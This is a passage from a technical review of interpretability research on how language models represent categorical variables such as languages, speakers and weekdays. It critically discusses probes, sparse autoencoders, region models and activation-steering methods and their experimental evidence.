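The closest evidence on speakers comes from Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines* (2026). They gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". To test whether the activation at one token contains the traits of several characters, they trained a probe with several sets of weights, or slots, and let it choose between them. With one slot, the probe identified 29.7 percent of the traits, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. A second slot raised this to 47.0 percent, and four slots to 56.3 percent.

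One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The two slots' weights were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so "patient" has a different direction depending on whose trait it is. The similarities between the 15 traits also followed different patterns in the two slots, with a correlation of only 0.34. This suggests that even the concept geometry of a category can depend on which person it describes, although noise in the weights would also lower the correlation.

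The model doesn't use everything the probe can read. Replacing the activations where the previous character's trait is readable had almost no effect on the model's answers to questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", but it did affect its answers about who came next in the list.

Bogdan and Lindsey then let the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. They found that one slot held the characters the current speaker had described earlier, so its contents switched between the user's characters and the assistant's as the turns alternated. They found no slot permanently assigned to either speaker. Traits that the user or the assistant claimed for themselves got no special treatment.

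This resembles the "mine" and "yours" stones of the Othello model. Suppose a model represents only two features, which add together: whose turn it is, and whether a character came from the side whose turn it is. Then no linear probe can tell the user's characters from the assistant's across all turns, although a probe restricted to the assistant's turns could.

### What a probe for "user A" might find

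Suppose an engineer trains a probe to detect Ann in group chats where she always speaks first. The probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting the first speaker, but it would then mistake Ben for Ann in a chat that Ben opens. If Ann's position varies, the probe could still rely on the token "Ann" or her writing style. None of these cues is a representation of Ann as a person that persists across conversations.

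A probe may also miss information that is held elsewhere in the model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the last token of Llama 3.1 70B doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A model can retrieve a fact when a question requires it, so a probe at the end of a chat may find no complete record of who said what. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updated bindings to a small set of attention heads. In Gemma models, the signal was clear in both the queries and the keys (the vectors compared to compute attention weights), but in Llama models it was clear mainly in the keys.

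There is very little direct evidence on the geometry of user identity. Studies of user types report probe accuracies and steer models between contrasting groups, but none establishes whether the groups form a simplex, a row or something else. For speakers, the main evidence comes from fictional characters and a conversation with only two sides. A better test would use at least three speakers and keep the words fixed while changing who says them. *Voices as Handles* (2026) uses similar controls, such as assigning turns to other speakers or giving every turn a new speaker, to test whether models answer questions about speakers correctly. It does not measure how the speakers are arranged in activation space.

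## Searching for categories without labels

The studies of language, personas and users all started from labels that researchers had chosen. A model may also represent categories that nobody has thought to label, such as the kind of document in its input. Researchers search for these categories by looking for structure in the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### What a single unit can detect

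An SAE's encoder takes an activation x and computes the unit activations z = g(Wᵀx + b), where g sets most of them to zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the units' directions and c is a fixed vector.

An SAE's encoder design determines which activations can switch a unit on. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) compares the most common designs. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a unit is on when a linear score exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each unit is effectively a one-vs-rest probe trained without labels, so it can't pick out the middle one of three languages whose activations lie along a line.

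A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 it would work like a multiclass probe and could pick out the middle language, but in practice k is often 64 or more, and a unit for Dutch competes with units for every other property of the text. A fixed k is also a problem because some concepts need more dimensions than others. On synthetic clusters, Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK SAEs made large errors on clusters with more than k dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no good unit for a cluster that a flat boundary couldn't separate.

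A group of ReLU units can separate some concepts that a single unit cannot. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples, whose convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains them. The paper proves that a single unit can separate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of all other examples. A group of units that must all be on at once can separate the concept if its hull contains no other examples.

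Suppose English, Dutch and German lie at −1, 0 and 1. If one unit turns on above −0.5 and another turns on below 0.5, both are on only for Dutch. But someone who inspects the units one at a time will label them "Dutch or German" and "English or Dutch", and conclude that the SAE has no unit for Dutch. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

### Three languages in one dictionary

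The training penalty on unit activity affects how an SAE represents a variable with three values. Suppose a model represents English, Dutch and German as orthogonal arrows of length 1, and every token is in one of these languages. If the fixed vector c is at the origin, each token needs an activity of 1. If c moves to the average of the three tips, each tip is √(2/3), or about 0.82, away, so the same reconstruction incurs a smaller penalty. The units now point from the centre of a triangle to its corners, with a cosine of −1/2 between each pair. The dictionary therefore contains a simplex, as it would if the data had been centred, even though the model used orthogonal arrows.

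Dorrell derives the best position for c when the dictionary is wide and the penalty very small. It is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If more than half of the tokens are English, that point is English itself. The cheapest dictionary then has units for Dutch and German but none for English, which is what the decoder produces when both units are off. The same could happen to the usual persona of a chatbot. If most tokens have no value at all, c stays at "none" and each value keeps its own arrow. (These results treat the variable in isolation. A real SAE has to choose one c for all variables together.)

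Tokens whose category is uncertain can lead to extra units. In a triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a token that is equally likely to be English or Dutch lies halfway along an edge, at distance 0.5 from the centre. The two corner units can rebuild it with an activity of 0.5 each, or 1 in total, but a new unit that points straight at it needs only 0.5. The penalty therefore favours a separate unit for "English or Dutch", and for every other mixture. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary this splitting can continue until every direction in which data lie has its own unit. Researchers call it tiling when many units each cover a small part of a shape.

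Ordinary noise can have a similar effect. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes an SAE with many units trained on two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A solution that used far more than two units had a lower loss than one that used a single unit per cluster, regardless of the strength of the penalty or the amount of data.

A value can also be split across units by context. Under Dorrell's conditions, an optimal dictionary can't contain a unit that is on only when another unit is on, unless the two have the same direction. It therefore can't have one unit for Dutch and another, with a different direction, for Dutch legal texts. Training instead produces two units that are never on together, such as "Dutch legal texts" and "other Dutch".

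The number of units doesn't show how many values a category has, and no single unit shows that those values exclude one another. That information is only in how often units are on together, which is ambiguous. Two units that are never on together could stand for Dutch and German, two kinds of Dutch text, the two ends of a temperature scale, or two unrelated topics.

### A search for simplices in Gemma

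Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for the kind of belief simplices that small transformers form when they learn from hidden Markov models. The search used a public SAE with 16,384 units for layer 20 and had three steps:

- Sort the units into 512 groups, and in a second run into 768, so that the decoder directions in each group lie close to a subspace with few dimensions.
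- Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and train a small network to express each result as a mixture of two to seven corners.
- Keep the groups for which adding corners stops helping much after three or four.

Thirteen groups remained, eleven with three corners and two with four. They contained between 4 and 26 units each.

The sorting step can find a triangle because its three corner units lie in a plane. It can't find values with orthogonal units this way, since any three orthogonal directions span three dimensions. The search is therefore more likely to find triangles than orthogonal arrangements.

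Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The method recovered all five, with an R² between 0.31 and 0.89 and an average of 0.61. But these results came from the best of many settings, and in Gemma the correct answer isn't known, so it can't be used to identify the best setting.

A group of units can fit a simplex simply by tiling some region, even if the positions between the corners mean nothing. To test for this, Levinson took the 50 possible next tokens whose probabilities varied most and predicted their log-probabilities in two ways, from the simplex coordinates and from each unit alone. If the coordinates represent a mixture, they should predict better than the best single unit. Five of the thirteen groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior of the simplex:

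| Group | Suggested meaning | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Syntactic role (unclear) | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | Syntactic complexity | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_504 | Syntactic role | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_471 | Grammatical person or complexity (unclear) | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 768_596 | Grammatical person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

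As a control, Levinson sorted the units into random groups. Three of these passed the geometric screening, but none passed the prediction test. The caption of the results table is probably wrong to say that one random group passed in the interior. In the table itself, none of the three groups' coordinates won on any of the 50 tokens there, and the abstract and conclusion also report no passes.

Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. All five of the sixteen groups that passed were real, but there would be a 29 percent chance of this even if real and random groups were equally likely to pass. The random groups were also mostly larger than the real ones, with 17, 47 and 51 units. Larger groups have a harder test to pass, because the best of 51 units is likely to predict better than the best of six.

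Levinson also steered the model towards the corners and had another model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The eight real groups scored 0.28 on average (from 0.118 to 0.419), almost the same as the random groups, which averaged 0.26 (from 0.150 to 0.358). The group for grammatical person scored highest, and Levinson emphasises that it is the only one that passed the prediction test and also steered well. But no other group could have done both, because Levinson left the other four that passed the prediction test out of the steering test. The judging model couldn't reliably recognise enough of their corners.

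### Passing the test without mixtures

A plain category can pass the prediction test even if the model never represents a mixture. Suppose three values are equally common, each has its own unit, and the log-probability of some token is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the value. The best single unit explains 75 percent of the variance in that log-probability because it only separates one value from the other two, while the simplex coordinates separate all three and explain all of it. The three coordinates sum to one, so only two can vary freely, and it would be fairer to compare them with the best pair of units.

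The group for grammatical person looks like such a category. At each corner, one unit accounted for at least 97 percent of the group's activity. In the interior, where mixtures should matter most, the coordinates had no predictive value (R² of −0.003), while the best single unit explained 9 percent of the variance.

The category may not have three usable values. Its corners are supposed to stand for third, first and second person. About 78 percent of the examples near a corner were near the second-person one, yet the judging model recognised texts from that corner only 7 percent of the time. Steering worked mainly between third and first person, which a single line could explain. The grammatical-person label is also uncertain, because automatic descriptions of the three dominant units mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, but not grammatical person.

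Group 512_181 is better evidence for mixtures because its coordinates also explained more of the variance in the interior than the best unit did (23.5 percent versus 16.0 percent). However, its corners have no clear meaning, and Levinson notes that its 26 units may combine several overlapping distinctions. Such a combination would also predict better than any single unit.

### Curved variables in pieces

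Temperature is continuous, so it has no separate values for units to represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested what SAEs do with such variables. The researchers made artificial activations from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with each activation the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs that kept between 3 and 25 units active for each input.

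An SAE can represent a whole shape compactly, using a few units as coordinates. In this experiment, that worked best when the SAE kept about four units. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, describes two other outcomes: shattering, where each unit covers its own small part of the shape, and dilution, where a larger number of units cover overlapping parts.

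All five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, and none represented the model's curved variables compactly. One unit responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Some units responded to the last digit of a year and others to the decade. Different units were most active around different days of the week. An SAE can therefore make days on a circle look like separate categories, so a unit for Tuesday is not evidence for either a circle or a simplex.

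The next problem is to find out which units belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped units with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this with other methods in a small test, using three units for each of three variables, and similarity of direction failed to recover the groups. Statistics of which units were on together worked better. One successful method was an Ising model, which comes from physics:

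P(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

Here s_i is +1 if unit i is on and −1 if it is off. h_i reflects how often unit i is on in general, and J_ij reflects the direct tendency of units i and j to be on together. Mutually exclusive units would have a strongly negative J_ij, meaning that they tend not to be on together. But cold and hot would get a negative value just as Dutch and German would.

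Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama, as well as one nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. The groups may be more reliable than their individual units. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the individual units matched poorly, but each SAE's units together arranged the examples of a given variable in much the same way. Even so, Goodfire doubts that sorting SAE units after training is the most efficient way to find such shapes, and is developing other designs.

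Tiling may also leave too few units for rare categories. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of units divided up the circle. In their model, a feature that is simply on or off gains nothing from a second unit. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so many units that an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra units soon stopped helping. They leave open which case is closer to real models. If extra units do keep helping in real models, an SAE could miss a rare category that the model represents.

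### Regions instead of directions

Another approach divides activation space into regions. In *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B are described by a mixture of factor analysers, a set of Gaussian clusters that are each stretched along a few directions of their own:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, and the ten columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary inside it. For any activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to each region. These probabilities sum to one, so the method builds in mutual exclusion.

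Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Many themes extended over several regions. Among 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and several neighbouring regions together covered emotions. *MAxBench* trains a mixture with 9,000 regions but keeps only the one that best separates a concept's examples from other text. That region could cover only part of a category like emotions.

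Shafran and colleagues also tested whether a few components, selected using labels, control facts the model has learned about an entity, such as its language. For language in Llama, regions scored 67.3, compared with 56.8 for an SAE and 69.1 for the best method that learns directly from labels. In Gemma, the region centres alone did about as well as the full description, which suggests that these facts depend mainly on which cluster an activation is in. For a variable that marks a position in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced the score from 80 to 39.

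They also report that 96 percent of a typical description was interpretable, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. The comparison favours regions because it weights each part of a description by its length. A region's centre is long because it includes the average activation that all text shares, while the SAE's fixed vector isn't counted.

Regions are a poor fit for activations that encode several variables at once. Four languages and three tones require twelve regions, one for each combination, so no single region represents Dutch across all tones. An SAE could instead use four units for language and three for tone. Bhalla and colleagues proved a general version of this result for variables that are represented by vectors in separate subspaces and added together. They also found that a mixture of factor analysers explained about 55 percent of the variance in Llama's activations. An SAE design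 by Hindupur and colleagues, which measures distances to learned prototypes and makes all unit activations sum to one, explained 62 percent. The ordinary SAEs explained at least 84 percent.

### Building in the hierarchy

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE based on the theory of Park and colleagues, in which a category has one vector and its values form a polytope. Each top-level unit stands for a category such as "dog" and has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child units for the values. Only the highest-scoring child in each small SAE can be on.

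In Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level units. It also produced fewer duplicate units across languages. When the model read the same sentence in English and French, the two versions shared 3.8 of their eight most active units on average, compared with 3.1 for a standard SAE.

Some of the categories the SAE learned are plausible, such as question words with children for "what", "where" and "who". But the design forces the children to exclude one another even when their meanings are compatible. The children of an airport unit responded to US airports, to the word "airport" and to airport size, all of which can apply at once. The 16 children share a subspace of four dimensions, while a simplex with 16 corners needs 15. Because only one child can be on at a time, the SAE can't describe an activation between two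 values as a mixture of both.

### Testing a search on known categories

Levinson argues that confirming a belief simplex in ordinary text requires datasets that reliably label the hidden variable, and that these don't yet exist for properties such as grammatical role. They do exist for the language a text is written in, but Levinson searched English web pages and so was unlikely to find a language variable. Someone could repeat the search on multilingual text and use the language labels only at the end, to check whether the units for Dutch, German, English and Swedish are in one group and whether ambiguous openings such as "warm water is" lie between the corners for the languages they could belong to.

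The text that Jerpelea generated with a hidden eight-valued variable would allow a stricter test, because the ideal belief state is known for every token. Running the search on the student trained without the variable would show how often the search finds a simplex that isn't there. If the text had several hidden variables, researchers could also estimate what share of real categories the search misses. Neither error rate is known yet for any of these methods, so a group found in Gemma still needs to be tested with labels and interventions, and finding no group is only weak evidence that the model has none.

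## Steering experiments that compare the shapes

Steering can test a proposed shape more directly than probing can. Each shape implies where a given vector will move an activation, and the model's output shows whether that prediction was right.

### Removing the current value

Suppose a model represents four languages as unit vectors A, B, C and D at right angles, and is currently writing in B. An engineer who wants A might take the mean activation for A, subtract the mean for the other three languages, and add the result:

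B + (A − (B + C + D)/3) = A + (2/3)B − (1/3)C − (1/3)D

This adds all of A but leaves two thirds of B in place. Subtracting only the current language lands exactly on A:

B + (A − B) = A

The remainder matters because raising one language's score lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the score for each language is five times the dot product between the activation and that language's vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At A itself, the probability of A is 98 percent. After the first step above, it is only 84 percent, and the probability of B is 16 percent. To remove B completely with this vector, the engineer would have to add it three times, giving 3A − C − D. That point is 2.4 units from A, farther than the 1.4 units between any two languages.

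With K values, one such step leaves 1 − 1/(K−1) of the current value in place. This is half for three values and 99 percent for a hundred. For two values it is zero, because "the rest" then contains only the current value. A method that works for yes/no concepts can therefore fail for languages. The result is the same for a regular tetrahedron as for orthogonal arrows, because both steering vectors are differences between centroids and don't depend on the origin.

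Switching a one-of-many variable therefore requires removing the current value as well as adding the new one. The more successful language-steering methods do this by subtracting the source language. An engineer who doesn't know the current value can overwrite it:

a ← a + P(c_A − a)

Here c_A is the centroid for A, and P projects onto the K−1 dimensions in which the centroids differ. In those dimensions, the activation ends up at c_A whether it started at B, C or D. But this also erases anything else the model stores in those dimensions.

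The best steering vector can depend on the starting point even in a flat space, so this dependence doesn't show that the space is curved. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped a model's starting activations into clusters and calculated a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the single overall vector, which the paper gives as one reason why its nonlinear method sometimes beat a linear one. A flat tetrahedron also needs different vectors for different starting points. The cosine between A − B and the one-against-the-rest vector for A is 0.82 for four languages, and it falls towards 0.71 as the number of languages grows.

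### Sampling a whole category

*MAxBench* tests whether a method has found the part of activation space that represents a whole category. The categories are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each member, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end in its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". The researchers fitted the methods to the activations just before the last word. They held back some members, or a whole group such as reptiles, to see whether a method could generalise from an incomplete list.

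They then drew random points p from the shape that each method had found, and mixed each point into the model's activation h while it answered an unrelated prompt:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

Points from a good representation of animals should reliably make the model mention an animal, and different points should produce different animals. The benchmark measures the first property, exclusivity, with a concept score from 0 to 2. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover individual animals and groups such as birds and fish. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, diversity, fluency and instruction-following scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Another language model judged the answers.

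Five of the ten methods fit an affine subspace, p = Lz + b. The offset b is the category's mean activation, L contains up to 16 directions, and z is random. Two methods use a single direction through the origin. The others use SAE directions, one region of a Gaussian mixture, or a curve. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompting and random points scattered in all directions around the centroid. The table leaves out the curve, which they tested mainly on days. The models are from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 families.

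| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspaces | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Mixture region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Random points around centroid | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Single direction, difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single direction, trained | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
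| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

### Why the offset matters

Much of the affine methods' advantage comes from the offset. When the researchers kept the directions but moved the offset to the origin, scores fell in all four models.

The mixing formula helps explain this. All activations share a large average component, m, and an animal centroid is m plus a component specific to animals. Suppose α is 0.5. If the sampled point p is near the centroid, the new activation still contains all of m, half from h and half from p. If p is near the origin, the new activation loses half of m, which leaves the model in a state unlike those it normally produces.

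The sampling rule, as the paper describes it, also puts single directions at a disadvantage. The random coefficient z comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half the samples along an "animal" direction point away from animals. The difference-in-means direction had concept scores of only 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the model. The researchers also tried the usual steering method, which adds a positive multiple of such a vector, but the answers often covered only a few members of the category.

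The benchmark is better evidence that a category has a location than that it needs many dimensions. Varying the number of directions in an affine subspace from 1 to 16 generally made little difference to the score. In Gemma 3 1B, the difference-in-means direction had a diversity score of 1.42, close to the affine methods' 1.49 to 1.55. A simplex with 30 animals would need 29 dimensions, so one might expect variety to increase steadily with each added direction. Some of the variety may come from the prompts instead.

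The directions matter in the larger models. Steering Llama and Qwen towards random points around the centroid made their text much less fluent. In Gemma 3 27B, the text stayed fairly fluent but rarely mentioned the category. The affine methods also generalised beyond their training lists. In Gemma 3 1B, the best two averaged 72 mentions of an animal that wasn't on the list, compared with 41 for difference in means and 6 for the trained direction.

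No steering method consistently beat prompting. Asking the model to include an animal or a country gave the best average score in the three larger models. Steering had a clear advantage only in Gemma 3 1B, which often failed to follow such requests. Across all steered outputs, those with higher concept scores tended to score lower on following the original instruction.

The curved method in *MAxBench* fits a smooth curve through the centroids in sequence, so it only works for ordered values. On days, the curve scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, above prompting (1.87) and the affine methods (1.76 to 1.84). But it used all seven days, while the other methods used only some of them. With some days hidden, the curve scored 1.84 in that model, level with the best affine method, and fell below all five affine methods in Llama and Qwen. Any benefit from the curve may be hard to detect with this test, because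 a model can mention all seven days equally often without representing their order.

### Steering along a curve

Order matters more when steering passes through intermediate values. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, reduced the averages to 64 principal components, and fitted a smooth curve through them in calendar order. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

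They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities. When the right answer is Friday, the model assigns most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to the neighbouring days, so the outputs for the seven days form a loop too. They took the square root of each probability before measuring distances between outputs, which turns the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between distributions, into straight-line distance.

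The first two columns of the table below show how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the model's output strayed from that curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Values | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
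| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In the steering tests, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on a path from one value to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight lines, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day.

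### What the curve adds to the evidence

The high correlations along the curve are weaker evidence of a curved surface in the model than they seem. Suppose the 26 letters lay at the corners of a regular simplex, all equally far apart. A curve drawn through the corners in alphabetical order would have steps of roughly equal length, so the distance along it from C to Q would be about 14 steps. The output curve also passes through the letters in order, so distances along the two curves would be roughly proportional, and the correlation would be close to 1 without any curved surface. A fairer test would compare straight-line distances between activations with straight-line distances between outputs.

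The straight-line correlations are more informative. If the days and months each lay evenly on a flat circle, the correlation between straight-line distances and distances around the circle would be about 0.99 for days and 0.97 for months. The measured values are 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months, so the months in particular must also vary in other dimensions, as they would if they formed a partly flattened simplex.

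Teleportation also fits a simplex better than a flat circle. If the days lay on a flat circle and the model chose the nearest one, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the days were the corners of a regular simplex, represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.71 from each of them and 1.22 from every other day, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. Later layers may complicate this, but the jump doesn't require a curved surface.

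Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a smooth path through the outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42. Part of this agreement is expected, because passing near the Tuesday centroid is an obvious way to produce the output "Tuesday". Still, the search could have found quite different activations that produce the same answers, and it didn't.

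A test with a learned grid is harder to explain by word associations, because the researchers assigned unrelated words to the points of a five-by-five grid. They gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk across the grid, then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Steering along the sheet in one direction moved the predicted position vertically and left the horizontal position almost unchanged. Steering along straight lines again produced jumps.

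They also trained a small video model to predict the movement of a car in a valley. Steering along the straight path produced frames with a blurred car or one in an ambiguous position, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 for distances along the curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. However, the position probabilities in this experiment are calculated directly from the distances between activations and position centroids, so the two curves are not independent measurements and the frames are the better evidence.

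The experiments measured only the next token, so they don't show whether a curved path gives better control over longer text. Drawing the curve also requires putting the categories in order, and languages or animals have no agreed order. Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, nonetheless calls manifold geometry "a practical blueprint for steering model behavior".

### Filled and hollow shapes

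Steering in a straight line between two values is a mistake if the line passes through points the model doesn't use. This may happen with weekdays arranged in a circle, because the model may use points on the circle but not those inside it. It doesn't happen in a belief simplex, where every point inside represents a legitimate state of uncertainty.

A model may first assign all its probability to a text being English and then receive evidence that it is Dutch. If its activations form a belief simplex, they should move along the straight edge between the English and Dutch corners. If they followed a curve through the German corner instead, the model would temporarily assign all its probability to a language for which it has no evidence.

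Halfway from Monday to Thursday could mean a time around Tuesday night, which is a point on a curve through the days, or an even chance of Monday and Thursday, which is a point on an edge of a belief simplex. There is no agreed language between Dutch and German, so halfway between them can only mean an even chance of each, except in text that mixes the two.

Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of deviation favours the first meaning. They fitted the output curve to questions with one correct answer, so it contains no even split between Monday and Thursday. Such a split is −log √0.5, or 0.35, away from an output that puts all its probability on either day, so it would count as unnatural even if the prompt made both days equally plausible. But a split between two days can't explain why unrelated tokens became more likely, so at least some of the straight paths left the states the model normally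 uses.

The same ambiguity affects the experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues steered a model's prediction from a mean of 300 towards 700. The straight path widens the spread of the predictions, which is wrong if the goal is predictions around 500, but correct if the mean could be either 300 or 700. Steering with the difference between the probe weights for the two means also widened the spread. A path based on the probes for all the intermediate means kept the spread close to its original value, but only between about 300 and 500.

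In small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, replacing one belief with another produced nearly the correct predictions, which is good evidence that the interior is usable. There is little such evidence for large pretrained models. Steering with the group of SAE units that Levinson considers the best candidate moved the model between some of the group's corners, but the group's coordinates had no predictive value in the interior.

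Language would be a good test case. Researchers could steer a model's representation of an unambiguous text to where the representations of ambiguous openings such as "warm water is" lie, then compare the next-word probabilities with those for the ambiguous openings. Matching probabilities would support a filled shape, whereas incoherent text or unrelated words would suggest a hollow one.

### Straight lines at the output layer

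Even when every point on a straight line produces sensible text, the midpoint need not be an even mixture of the endpoints. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied this at the output layer, where moving halfway between two activations averages their scores. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the average into a geometric mean of the probabilities:

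P_half(y) ∝ √( P₀(y) · P₁(y) )

For example, suppose a Dutch context and a German context give these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Dutch context | German context | Straight-line midpoint | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch only | 80% | 1% | 24% | 40.5% |
| German only | 1% | 80% | 24% | 40.5% |
| Shared by both | 19% | 19% | 52% | 19% |

The midpoint favours words that fit both contexts (a logical AND), while a mixture keeps words that fit either (a logical OR). Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. An image model gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a higher probability between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

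To get a mixture, one can draw the straight line in a different set of coordinates. For each activation λ, Park and colleagues calculate the average of the output vectors γ(y), weighted by the model's probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

These are called dual coordinates. At the midpoint between two contexts in these coordinates, the model's output is an even mixture of their two output distributions, or the closest distribution to it that the output layer can produce. A belief simplex could therefore be flat in a middle layer but correspond to a curved set of activations at the output layer.

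### Changing one property and preserving the rest

Park and colleagues use the dual coordinates for steering as well. To avoid the mismatch that Yao and colleagues warn about, dual steering adds a probe's weight vector β to φ(λ) instead of to the activation itself. In practice, it takes many small steps, each in a direction v that solves

(Cov(γ | λ) + εI) v = β

Here Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current predictions. When the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words, this covariance is close to zero in some directions, and the equation has no reliable solution without the small term εI.

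The exact form of dual steering finds the activation that gives the probe a chosen reading while changing the output distribution least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model's probabilities divide cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, this method also best preserves everything unrelated to the concept. For example, suppose "He is my" could continue with "father" or "friend", and an engineer wants to change male to female. The probability of "father" should move to "mother", and "friend" should keep its probability.

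Park and colleagues compared ordinary and dual steering on several contrasts in Gemma 3 4B, including English to French, and on an image model. Both reached the target, but dual steering preserved the other probabilities better. When they steered the image model from "cat" to "dog" by adding the probe's weights, a picture containing both animals temporarily became the most likely result. Dual steering moved probability from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs without making the picture of both more likely.

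Ordinary steering sometimes did well too, especially with difference-in-means vectors and when most of the probability was already on words affected by the concept. All the tests used pairs of values and the final layer. With four languages, a probe for English against French would not specify what should happen to Dutch and German. The geometry of the final layer also may not hold in the middle layers, where people usually steer.

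### Steering with a nonlinear classifier

A precomputed vector can't adapt to the activation's current position, but a gradient can. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed a method called K-Steering for this purpose. They trained a small neural network to identify one of K labels from an activation, then changed the activation to raise the scores of the labels they wanted and lower those they wanted to avoid:

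a ← a − η∇L, where L = mean score of labels to avoid − mean score of labels wanted

Each step has size η. The datasets contained questions that a model could answer in six tones, such as casual or empathetic, or in ten debating styles.

The choice of L matters for a variable whose values exclude one another. With a linear classifier, the gradient of A's score is the weight vector w_A, wherever the activation starts. The gradient of A's log-probability is

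w_A − Σ p_k w_k

At B, where p_B is close to 1, the gradient is nearly w_A − w_B, so the step removes B automatically. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the activation approaches A. K-Steering uses the raw scores, so the user may have to list the current value as one to avoid. Tones aren't strictly exclusive, since an answer can be both casual and concise.

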